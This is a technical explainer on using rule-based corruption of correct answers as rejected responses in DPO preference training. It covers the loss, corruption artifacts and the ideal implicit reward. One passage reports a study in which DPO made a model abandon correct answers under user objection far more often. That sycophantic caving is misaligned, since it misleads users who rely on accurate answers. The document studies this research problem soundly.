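# Rule-Based Corruption of Correct Answers as Rejected Responses in Preference Training

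## What a rule-made rejected response is

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer called the chosen response, and a worse answer called the rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

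One easy way to get the worse answers for preference training is to damage correct ones with a short program that might change a number, swap two names, reverse a less-than sign in code, or delete the last paragraph. Such a program is a corruption rule. Its output becomes the rejected response, paired with the original answer as the chosen response.

In an example word problem, Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 8 to her brother and splits the rest evenly among 4 friends. How many pencils does each friend get?

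| Step | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 3 × 12 = 36 |
| 2 | 36 − 8 = 28 | 36 − 8 = 26 |
| 3 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 |

The rule changed one number, so step 2 now gives 36 − 8 as 26. Step 3 still uses 28, and the final answer is still right. A pupil who believed that 36 − 8 is 26 would have divided 26 by 4 and ended up with six and a half pencils each. A model could therefore learn from either of two differences between the rejected response and the correct one. The rejected response contains a subtraction error, and its step 3 doesn't follow from its step 2, which seldom happens in ordinary mistakes.

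### The training loss

Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given answers but sees no examples of what not to write. To use such examples, developers originally trained a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits the language model directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers still use DPO, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) both describe models whose training included a DPO stage.

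DPO works with two copies of the model. One changes during training. The other, the reference model, stays frozen, normally at the point where SFT left it, and provides the baseline for measuring change. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. It takes three lines to write down:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(y) &= \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\\
m &= \beta\,\bigl(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\bigr)\\
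\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected response (think of "winner" and "loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model.
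- $\beta$ is a positive number that scales the changes. The smaller it is, the further the model has to move from the reference model to bring the loss down by a given amount.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how training has changed the likelihood of an answer $y$. A value of 2 means the answer is now twice as likely as it was under the reference model. The margin $m$ is how much more training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. The loss falls as the margin grows.

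At the start the two copies are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the correct pencil solution and halves that of the damaged one. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the value that Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used for similar altered-number pairs in *PORT*, the margin rises to 0.28 and the loss falls to 0.564. Halving the probability of the correct solution and cutting that of the damaged one to an eighth would produce the same loss, because the loss depends only on the margin. This is a concern when the two answers are nearly identical, and Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, added a term to the loss to stop the probability of correct solutions from collapsing.

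Notice also that nothing in the formula refers to correctness. The loss depends on probabilities of text and on which text carries which label.

### Four sources of rejected responses

In the original recipe, both answers are sampled from the SFT model, and people say which they prefer. Developers now often use another model as the judge. For LLM-jp-4, they sampled four answers to each prompt, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. In mathematics, a comparison with the known answer can replace the judge. Xu and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem and paired one that reached the right result with one that did not. These rejected responses contain natural errors, which the model makes without being asked to. Such errors can be collected only if the model makes them, and a current model might solve the pencil problem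 correctly a thousand times in a row.

A weaker model makes more mistakes, so its answers can serve as rejected responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. They acknowledge that the labels are noisy, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. The Olmo 3 team, whose model is openly documented, applied the idea on a large scale after updating an older preference dataset with responses from better models and getting no improvement over the old data. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes this to the new models being "universally too good", so that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed enough.

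Developers can also ask a capable model to err on purpose. Xu and colleagues prompted the model to edit its own correct steps by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) made several flawed versions of each correct piece of reasoning, using seven named kinds of error for mathematics (such as arithmetic slips, mismatched units and dropped cases) and seven for code. They used the results to train a reward model, not for DPO. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes furthest in this direction, describing a model trained with a reward that is highest for tidy, plausible solutions that end in a wrong answer.

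The remaining method is a corruption rule, which creates the error without a language model. Lahlou and colleagues replaced every digit in a solution step with a random digit from 0 to 9 and left all other characters alone, so "36 − 8 = 28" might become "71 − 3 = 90". In *DiARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) worked on puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. They wrote 28 fixed edits for the correct output grid, such as shifting its whole contents sideways or adding noise to 5% of it.

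In practice people mix these. Yang and colleagues also used edits that GPT-5.4 helped to write. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained models to extract matching and conflicting statements from two texts. They took rejected responses from a weak model where they could, and elsewhere used a synthetic answer with wrong content but about the same length and structure as the correct one.

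### Why people use rules

The obvious advantage of making rejected responses by rule is the low cost. Geng and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o judge the preference data for one open model, Tülu 3, costs about $10,000. A rule that changes digits needs only a dataset of correct answers, with no judge or human annotator, and runs in moments on an ordinary computer.

The label is also almost certainly correct, because mathematical solutions are so sensitive to their numbers that almost any change breaks them. This is why Xu and colleagues could trust even small models to inject errors. A random edit can still turn one true statement into another. Answers from a weak model are less reliable as rejected responses because they may be correct. Lahlou and colleagues expected some of theirs to be valid steps, so they tried a version of DPO designed for unreliable labels. It gave no benefit,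 and they ended up corrupting the digits in the weak model's answers as well.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general argument for rules in *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning*. To stop a model from repeating itself, they made rejected responses by inserting repeated patterns into good answers. They argue that if a model writes its own rejected responses, some will be good answers wrongly labelled as bad, and training will push hard against them because the model gives them high probability. They also argue that a rule can at worst produce an error the model would never have made, and that such an error has almost no effect under their loss. This last point does not fully apply to DPO, because their loss has no reference model, whereas every pair in DPO starts with a margin of zero, however improbable its rejected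 response.

Because the programmer chose the edit, its location and type are also known. In the pencil example, the only error is the result in step 2. Unlike sampling mistakes, choosing the edit lets people train directly against one particular weakness or study which kinds of error are worth training against.

Finally, a rule can make many rejected responses from one correct answer. The line "36 − 8 = 28" has five digits, so random digit replacement can turn it into 99,999 other lines. Lahlou and colleagues built datasets with one and with three rejected versions of each correct step, and could have built far larger ones with almost no extra work. But a model may not learn anything from the ten-thousandth corruption of the same line. Lahlou and colleagues wrote that rejected responses should ideally be almost correct, or contain errors that a person or a model might make. Random replacement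 can produce lines such as "71 − 3 = 90", which fit neither description.

### Errors or edits?

All of these advantages concern how the data is made. They don't settle the central question about rule-made rejected responses, which is whether training with them teaches a model to avoid errors or to recognise edits.

A corruption artifact is a feature that marks an answer as rejected regardless of its quality. For example, suppose every rejected response in a dataset contains a number that contradicts the next line. A model can then widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses, and so lower the loss, either by getting better at arithmetic or by giving contradictory lines lower probability. The second is a different skill and helps little with a wrong solution that is internally consistent. The model may therefore learn the artifact without getting better at arithmetic.

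DPO can amplify small differences between chosen and rejected responses. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected response had two. After training, it averaged 81. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed. Nothing in the pairs indicated that only a slight increase was intended, so training pushed the number of headings far beyond any in the data.

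The difference may also be invisible to someone reading the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Half of its preference data pairs a large model's answers with a tiny model's, and the large model is much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. DPO raised the rate at which Olmo 3 did this from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no examples of it in the data. Swapping the labels on the large-and-tiny pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%. Models wrote these pairs, so the result is not evidence about corruption rules themselves, but it shows that a developer can read the pairs, see only better and worse answers, and still train in another behavior.

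The LLM-jp-4 team discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that length would not reveal the label. Pairs made by changing a single digit automatically pass this filter, but they may reveal the label in other ways that nobody has thought to filter for.

### What could settle it

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the model that minimises the DPO loss, and it depends on how common each response is among the chosen responses compared with the rejected ones. This seems to support the pessimists, since an artifact appears only in rejected responses. But they also argue that the quality of rejected responses often matters little. If so, both the hopes and the fears about corruption rules are exaggerated.

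The most common evidence comes from experiments that train a model on the pairs with DPO and check whether its test scores rise. They often do. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.48 points over SFT on their grid puzzles, but that figure uses the best-performing kind of corruption for each model and benchmark. Individually, the four families of grid edit average gains of 1.66 to 2.04 points. A higher score on fresh problems is hard to explain if the model has learned only to spot edits. But it doesn't show how much of the training was wasted on learning to spot them, or whether another source of rejected responses would have worked better. That requires comparisons that hold the chosen responses fixed and change only the source of the rejected ones.

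A more direct approach is the transfer test, which trains a model on artificial errors and evaluates it on natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted rule-made errors into solutions and taught small models to announce and correct them. On Sudoku, one model noticed 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the errors that a model trained on clean solutions had made by itself. The training was supervised self-correction, not DPO, so the result is not direct evidence against preference training. It is still the most worrying result for users of corruption rules, because the rules reproduced natural errors well. On multiplication, the inserted errors covered at least 95% of the natural ones digit for digit, yet another model's detection rate fell from 83% on inserted errors to 20% on natural ones.

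Artifact checks test whether the edits leave a detectable trace and whether the model uses it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, points out that these are separate questions. Xin examined a multiple-choice dataset in which the right option is human text and the wrong ones are synthetic. A simple classifier that ignored meaning could tell them apart slightly better than chance, yet a model trained on the data relied on that cue no more than one trained on a paraphrased version without it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the training was a short run of reinforcement learning, done once per dataset. The model trained on the original data ended with 28% accuracy on questions where guessing earns 25%, so it had learned little of the task and had little chance to learn the shortcut.

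## How corruptions are made and what artifacts they leave

A corruption rule first finds something it can edit in a correct answer, such as a number or a comparison sign, and then edits it. Either step can leave a corruption artifact that marks the answer as rejected, such as an error that is always in the last number or a replacement number that nobody would write.

Many of these rules come from related fields, where people damage correct text to test software, audit a judge model or train an essay scorer. An edit leaves the same artifacts whatever its purpose, so we can learn from those fields what can go wrong.

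### Numbers

The crudest rule replaces every digit with a random one, as Lahlou and colleagues did. Take this correct line:

> 250 g of flour makes 10 biscuits, so 30 biscuits need 750 g.

The rule might turn it into this:

> 914 g of flour makes 07 biscuits, so 62 biscuits need 308 g.

The arithmetic is now wrong, as intended, but people rarely write a count of biscuits as "07". The rule gives one in ten multi-digit numbers a leading zero, so a solution with ten such numbers has a 65% chance of containing at least one ($1-0.9^{10}$). A model could use these zeros to identify most of the rejected responses without checking the arithmetic. The rule also changed 250, 10 and 30, which came from the question, so it accidentally introduced a second type of error, miscopying.

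Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, used a gentler rule to test whether judge models detect mistakes in mathematical solutions. The rule changes one number near the middle of the solution and leaves alone any number that appears in the question or the answer. It shifts the chosen number by one or two, transposes two of its digits, or changes a single digit, so 750 might become 751 or 705, but not 308. Wu and colleagues based their rules on mistakes they had seen trained models make in multiplication. One rule gets a carry wrong, but only in columns that add up to 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying.

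Even shifting a result by one leaves an artifact, because it turns an even number odd or an odd number even. A model can catch every such error by working out only whether each result should be odd or even, which is much easier than doing the sum but doesn't catch a natural error of 2 or 10. Changing the operation also leaves an artifact. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes replacing an arithmetic operator with its inverse. If the rest of the line stays the same, "36 + 8 = 44" becomes "36 − 8 = 44", in which subtracting 8 from 36 gives a larger number.

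### Names and negations

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studies how a language model responds when someone tampers with the documents it consults before answering. The tampering rules replace a name with another of the same kind from a fixed table, change a number, or insert a negation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides similar rules for researchers who study the inner workings of language models, including one that reverses who did what to whom.

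| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891. | Isaac Newton grew up in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891. |
| Negation | The human heart has four chambers. | The human heart does not have four chambers. |
| Role swap | The bank sued the builder. | The builder sued the bank. |

After the entity swap, the pronoun "she" no longer matches the name before it. A model could do well on pairs like this one by learning to avoid mismatched pronouns, without learning anything about Curie. Swapping names one at a time can also create unintended errors. In one of Fasolino's runs, according to the model's output, its documents placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", presumably because the rule had replaced Paris and France separately.

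*CECOR* (2026) builds false claims to train a model that corrects factual errors. It uses a more careful procedure that corrupts only one reasoning step at a time. When several facts in that step share an entity, it puts the same wrong entity into all of them and rewrites them as one coherent sentence. This rewriting is hard to do with a simple program.

A fixed substitution table also leaves a statistical trace. If Paris always becomes Madrid, then Madrid appears mostly in rejected responses, and the model may learn to avoid mentioning it. Swapping in both directions, so that Madrid also becomes Paris, fixes this. A rule that adds negations causes the same problem with "not" and "never", unless it also removes negations from correct sentences that have them. A role swap keeps the words of the sentence, so vocabulary is a weak clue to the corruption, but the result is sometimes implausible,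 as in "The sandwich ate the boy."

### Steps in a solution

Rules can also work on whole steps. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning by language models, includes rules that drop a random step, swap two neighbouring steps or insert an irrelevant note. Here is a correct solution for the price of two £40 shirts at 25% off:

1. The discount is 0.25 × 40 = 10.
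2. Each shirt costs 40 − 10 = 30.
3. Two shirts cost 2 × 30 = 60.

Deleting step 1 leaves the 10 in step 2 unexplained. Swapping steps 2 and 3 makes the solution double the sale price before calculating it. Duplicating step 2 adds a line but no new information.

If the rule doesn't renumber the steps, the corrupted solutions start at 2 or run 1, 3, 2, and the model can identify them by the numbering alone. Renumbering doesn't remove differences in length, which is probably the easiest artifact to learn. Deleting a step from a three-step solution makes it about a third shorter, and duplicating one makes it about a third longer. Swapping two steps and renumbering them changes neither the length nor the words, so the model can learn only from the order.

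### Program code

Software testers make small deliberate changes to working programs to find out whether their tests will fail. Each kind of change is a mutation operator, and the damaged program is a mutant. *STMutants* (2026), a dataset of mutants of industrial control programs, picks places where a programmer could plausibly slip, replaces a single token there, and leaves all the surrounding code byte for byte the same. This function has several such places:

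```python
# Adults are 18 or over.
def count_adults(ages):
    count = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age >= 18:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Changing `>=` to `>` leaves out the 18-year-olds:

```python
        if age > 18:
```

Changing 18 to 19 has the same effect if all ages are whole numbers, so two different operators can produce the same bug. Removing the condition counts everybody. Removing `count = 0` makes the function crash rather than return a wrong count, and a model can learn to avoid this type of error without understanding what the function is for.

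The comment is an artifact here because the rule leaves it unchanged, so it now contradicts the code. A model trained on such pairs might learn to prefer code that matches its comments. That preference would be useful, but it wouldn't help with bugs in uncommented code.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) damages Python projects to make exercises for coding agents. It uses 13 operators that edit the syntax tree, a representation of a program's grammatical structure. Some change one constant or sign. Others remove a loop, swap the two branches of an if-else, or shuffle the lines of a function. These larger edits can leave variables that are never used, or that are used before they have a value.

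Corrupting code by editing its syntax tree can leave an artifact, because Python's standard tool for turning the tree back into text discards comments and standardizes spacing. If only the rejected response goes through that tool, the missing comments reveal the label. Passing the chosen response through the same tool removes this difference.

### Sentences and blocks of text

Take a short paragraph:

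> Bees need flowers all summer. Many farms have none left by August. Farmers can therefore help by sowing late clover.

A sentence shuffle might produce this:

> Farmers can therefore help by sowing late clover. Bees need flowers all summer. Many farms have none left by August.

"Therefore" now follows from nothing. A block shuffle does the same with whole paragraphs, and leaves each paragraph readable. Truncation gives this:

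> Bees need flowers all summer. Many farms have none

Truncating a correct answer leaves a shorter text that stops mid-sentence. If the rule also removes the end marker, the special token with which a model finishes an answer, only the chosen responses have one. If the rule adds a new marker after the cut, the marker appears mid-sentence. Cutting between sentences avoids the mid-sentence ending, but the rejected response is still shorter. Taşaltı and colleagues cut the last quarter of a solution's reasoning and put the final answer back on a new line, which restores the ending, but the text visibly jumps to the result.

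Repetition is different, because the trace is the fault:

> Bees need flowers all summer.

If a developer wants a model to stop repeating itself, there is little risk in the model learning to recognise repetition. The remaining risk is that the model learns to recognise only exact copies, when it might naturally repeat itself in slightly different words.

Mim, Inoue and colleagues (2020), in *Corruption Is Not All Bad*, tried many such rules to train a model that scores how well students organise their essays. They first taught the model to tell damaged essays from originals, then trained it to give scores. Besides shuffling sentences and paragraphs, they exchanged connectives such as "because" and "although" within an essay. The model detected exchanged connectives with 100% accuracy and shuffled paragraphs with 89% accuracy. They suspected that the model was simply learning which sequences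 of connectives were normal.

Training on exchanged connectives, an easy task, did not improve the model's scores. Their mean squared error was 0.185 at best, against 0.175 for a baseline without this training. A mixture of paragraph corruptions reduced the error to 0.155. The shortcut is not the only likely cause, because the rule for finding connectives was also poor. Almost half of the "connectives" it found were not connectives (one was in "we have survived so far").

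Adding one more rule to the paragraph mixture, which inserted paragraphs from an essay on a different question, raised the error again, to 0.162. The rule was meant to disrupt the essay's organisation, but it also introduced a change of topic, which Mim and colleagues thought the model might be learning to spot.

### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval is a benchmark made of instructions that a program can check. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists its 25 types of constraint, which include required keywords, forbidden words, letter counts and a fixed number of paragraphs. To make a rejected response, a rule edits an answer that obeys the prompt so that it breaks one constraint. For example, if the prompt asks for two sentences about Lisbon that include the word "river", the rule could remove that word.

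> Before: Lisbon covers several hills beside a wide river. Yellow trams climb its steepest streets.

> After: Lisbon covers several hills beside a wide estuary. Yellow trams climb its steepest streets.

The second answer describes Lisbon just as well and is worse only because of the prompt, so careless rules are especially harmful here. If a rule breaks every ban on a word by inserting "beautiful", the model may learn to avoid "beautiful" regardless of the prompt. Including prompts that require the word, so that it also appears in chosen responses, would make the model's preference depend on the instruction.

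An edit meant to break one constraint can also break another. If a prompt asks for two sentences and the word "river", deleting the sentence that contains "river" breaks both constraints. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with one to six constraints each, drawn from 26 types, and has a deterministic checker for every constraint. The checkers were used for reinforcement learning, but a developer could also run them after an edit and keep the edited answer only if exactly one checker's result changes.

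### Whether the error carries forward

In the pencil problem, the rule corrupted the result of 36 − 8 = 28 and left the next step unchanged. Recomputing that step would remove the contradiction but leave half a pencil in the answer. Near misses that shift 28 by one or two always lead to a fraction when the next step is recomputed, because the shifted number is no longer a multiple of 4. Shifting 28 by 4 avoids the fraction, since 36 − 8 becomes 24 and each friend gets 6.

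A simple alternative to recomputing is to replace every occurrence of the correct final answer with the same wrong number. The steps then agree with the conclusion, although a line such as 28 ÷ 4 = 9 is still false. Taşaltı and colleagues compared this with other edits to 720 correct solutions and had three language models judge the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

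| Edit | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in mid-solution | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Wrong final answer, reasoning unchanged | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Two of the judges accepted a wrong answer more readily when the reasoning agreed with it, which suggests that consistent errors are harder to spot. None of the judges reacted measurably to a contradictory number in the middle of a solution. This is mildly reassuring for corruption methods that leave later steps unchanged, because the contradiction is evidently not obvious. But the judges saw one solution at a time, while a model trained with DPO sees thousands of labelled pairs and may well learn a cue that a judge overlooks.

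Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use formal logic to correctly recompute the steps that follow an inserted error. A process reward model scores every step of an answer instead of only the result, so its training data has to show where the reasoning first goes wrong. Chi and Wang start with a chain of deductions verified by a symbolic prover, a program that checks logical inferences. They then insert an error at one step, chosen to suit the rule used there. For example, if the rule says that exactly one of two things is true, the error may treat both as true or both as false. The prover then recomputes all the later steps from the false conclusion.

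Suppose that exactly one of two doors is open, that the front door is shut, and that the cat goes out if the back door is open and otherwise stays in.

| Step | Correct | Error, next step unchanged | Error, next step recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The back door is open. | The back door is shut. | The back door is shut. |
| 2 | The cat goes out. | The cat goes out. | The cat stays in. |

Chi and Wang then check that the damaged step is the first invalid one. The prover tries to derive that step's conclusion from the steps before it, and they discard the example if the derivation succeeds. Finally, they translate both chains into ordinary language with the same names and background story, so that the wording reveals as little as possible about which chain is corrupted.

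The check doesn't suit every error. About a fifth of their 20,000 training examples contain structural errors, such as circular reasoning or a missing step, where the conclusion may well be true. For these, they check that the step breaks the required order or direction of reasoning. One example is a seven-step proof that a character called Monkey Buns never took over the family bakery. The damaged version leaves out the fourth step but reaches the same conclusion. Most readers would call that a skipped step, since the missing fact does follow from what came before. As a rejected response in DPO, it would be shorter but still have the right conclusion, so the model could learn to show its working or merely to write more.

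The recomputed errors are not easy to find. On 100 of the damaged chains, GPT-5 identified the first bad step 57.5% of the time and Gemini-3.1 82.5%. When a reward model trained on the data chose among eight solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for each logic problem, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 0.528 to 0.591. Training also raised Llama's score for finding errors in mathematics, which was not in the training data, from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still poor. Chi and Wang did not train on the same errors with the later steps unchanged, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from recomputing those steps.

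Recomputing what follows an error works only when a program can carry out the steps. This is possible in arithmetic and logic, and in code, where running the program recomputes everything. Essays have no such steps. Another option is to have a language model continue from the error, as *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* describes. The text then reads naturally, but the model may recover and reach the right answer, so someone has to check the output.

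### Edits that leave the answer correct

If an edit doesn't make an answer worse, a good answer gets labeled as rejected. Replacing numbers with random ones seldom causes this problem, but other rules often do. For example, swapping the names in "Ana married Ben" doesn't change the meaning. Mim and colleagues found that some essays still read well after their connectives were exchanged, because connectives such as "since" and "because" mean much the same.

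Rules that swap or duplicate steps often produce rejected responses that are still correct. For example, if a solution calculates the price of the apples and then the price of the pears, those two steps can be swapped without introducing an error. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) uses this to make extra correct solutions, by mapping which steps depend on which and reordering the independent ones. A corruption rule needs the same map so that it swaps only steps where one uses the other's result. Whether a duplicated step counts as an error is subjective. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats redundancy as a flaw, but defines a redundant step as one that can be removed without affecting correctness.

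A rule meant to break an instruction can produce a response that still follows it. *CompliBench* (2026), which makes test dialogues in which an agent breaks its guidelines, gives the example of changing "at most 3 options" to "only 2 options". An agent that offers two options still obeys the original guideline. A response that does break an instruction may still pass a looser check. IFEval has a strict version and a loose one, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that the loose one also tries the response without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic markers, and passes it if any version obeys. If a rule breaks an instruction by adding "Sure, here you go" on a line of its own, the response fails the strict check but passes the loose one.

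For code, a developer can run the program to check whether an edit changed its behavior. Swapping the two numbers in an addition changes nothing, and testers call the result an equivalent mutant. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) describes running each mutant and its original on a large set of inputs and discarding the mutant if their outputs always match. In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues kept an edit only if it broke at least one test that had passed before, and 40.2% of the edits made by their 13 operators met this condition. The rest included both harmless changes and real bugs in code that no test covered, so the filter keeps almost no harmless changes but discards an unknown number of real bugs.

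A filter also changes the mix of errors. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes mutating Prolog programs to match how often real students make each kind of error. Replacing a variable almost always broke the program, so nearly all of those mutants passed the filter, while other kinds of mutants often failed it and became too rare. To compensate, the rule had to choose variable replacement 6 percentage points less often.

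### Requested and applied corruption

A rule can corrupt a text only if the text contains something the rule can change. Fasolino measured the effect of this limit in a test where the model received three passages with each question and each rule was set to corrupt one, two or all three. When set to corrupt all three, negation did so in 37% of cases, entity swap in 29% and number swap in 6%. Number swap rarely succeeded because most of the passages had no suitable number. In 418 of the 1,323 runs, the rule changed nothing.

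Fasolino had published a ranking of the three rules by how badly they misled the model, but withdrew it after seeing these figures. Although the same number of corruptions was requested under each rule, some rules changed more passages than others. The comparison could not be repaired, because no question had all three passages corrupted under both entity swap and number swap. The effect was much clearer when results were grouped by the number of passages actually changed. Among questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages, it answered wrongly 0.4% of the time with no passage changed, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

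In DPO, a rule that changes nothing produces a pair of identical answers. The two ratios in the loss are then always equal, so the margin stays at zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Such pairs are harmless, but they inflate the dataset. At Fasolino's rate, only about 6,800 of 10,000 pairs would actually differ. The remedy is to record when a rule has no effect. The rules in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* log "not fired" when a number shift leaves the text unchanged, and the toolkit from Seth and colleagues warns the user when both answers in a pair are identical.

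Some operators also apply in far more places than others. *PITMuS* (2026) reports 69,229 mutants from eight software systems, of which 35,739 came from removing conditions and 80 from flipping the sign of a number. A random training sample of these mutants would contain many missing conditions and almost no sign errors. *STMutants* limits each program to ten mutants and, where the limit allows, includes at least one from every operator that applies.

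For their extraction task, Hossain and Karmaker aimed to have replaced items in 45% to 55% of the rejected responses, since a replacement changes the length less than an omission or an addition. When the planned type of error was impossible, they made a replacement instead, and when no valid error was possible, they dropped the example. Dropping examples is sensible, but it changes which prompts remain in the dataset as well as the mix of errors. For example, if a rule corrupts numbers and discards every answer without one, the model gets no preference training on answers without numbers.

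## What the training loss predicts

Before training a model, we can use simple algebra to work out what the DPO loss favours and what a set of preference pairs does and doesn't teach. This can't tell us how a real network will behave, because a network can lower the same loss in many ways.

### The gradient

The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, lists how steeply a quantity rises with each of the model's weights. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so the margin moves only through the two log-probabilities, and the chain rule gives

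$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[v(y_w)-v(y_l)\bigr]$$

where $v(y)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer $y$, the change in the weights that raises the probability of $y$ fastest.

Each step therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both pushes, and it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin $m$ of 1 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Pairs the model already separates well have almost no further effect, and pairs it ranks the wrong way round get a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

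The weighting depends on the size of the margin but not its source, which is a drawback for corrupted answers. Suppose a model learns early in training that answers containing numbers like "07" are rejected ones, and its margin on those pairs rises to 4. The weight on their gradients then falls to about a twenty-eighth of its original value. This also weakens any training signal towards better arithmetic, so the model may learn little more from those pairs.

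### The best possible reward

Rafailov and colleagues call $r(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$ the implicit reward of a response. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. What reward would DPO learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model?

Fix a prompt, and suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution $p_+$ and rejected responses, independently, from a distribution $p_-$. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. They turn up together with $a$ as the chosen response with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and with $b$ as the chosen response with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. The average loss on these pairs is lowest when $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ equals the share of them in which $a$ is chosen:

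$$\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)=\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)+p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}$$

Solving for the difference in reward gives

$$r(a)-r(b)=\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}-\log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}$$

A single formula satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since the loss only ever compares answers to the same prompt. Pan and colleagues reach the same result by a different route and state it as a formula for the trained model:

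$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

So the reward that minimizes the training loss measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen source than of the rejected one. Any feature that separates the two sources affects this reward, even if it is unrelated to quality.

In a made-up example, a false line of arithmetic appears in 95% of rejected responses and 5% of chosen ones, and a number with a leading zero appears in 50% of rejected responses and 0.1% of chosen ones. If the two features occur independently within each source, their effects on the reward add up. A false line lowers the best reward by 5.9 and a leading zero lowers it by 6.9, so the ideal DPO model would avoid numbers like "07" even more strongly than false arithmetic.

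The exponent $1/\beta$ then magnifies any difference in how common an answer is among chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta$ at 0.2 the exponent is 5, so if an answer is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, its probability grows 32-fold relative to an answer that is equally common in both. This makes the runaway headings in the toy experiment by Geng and colleagues less surprising.

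Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that reliance on irrelevant features comes from the distribution of the data, so even unlimited pairs from the same source don't remove it.

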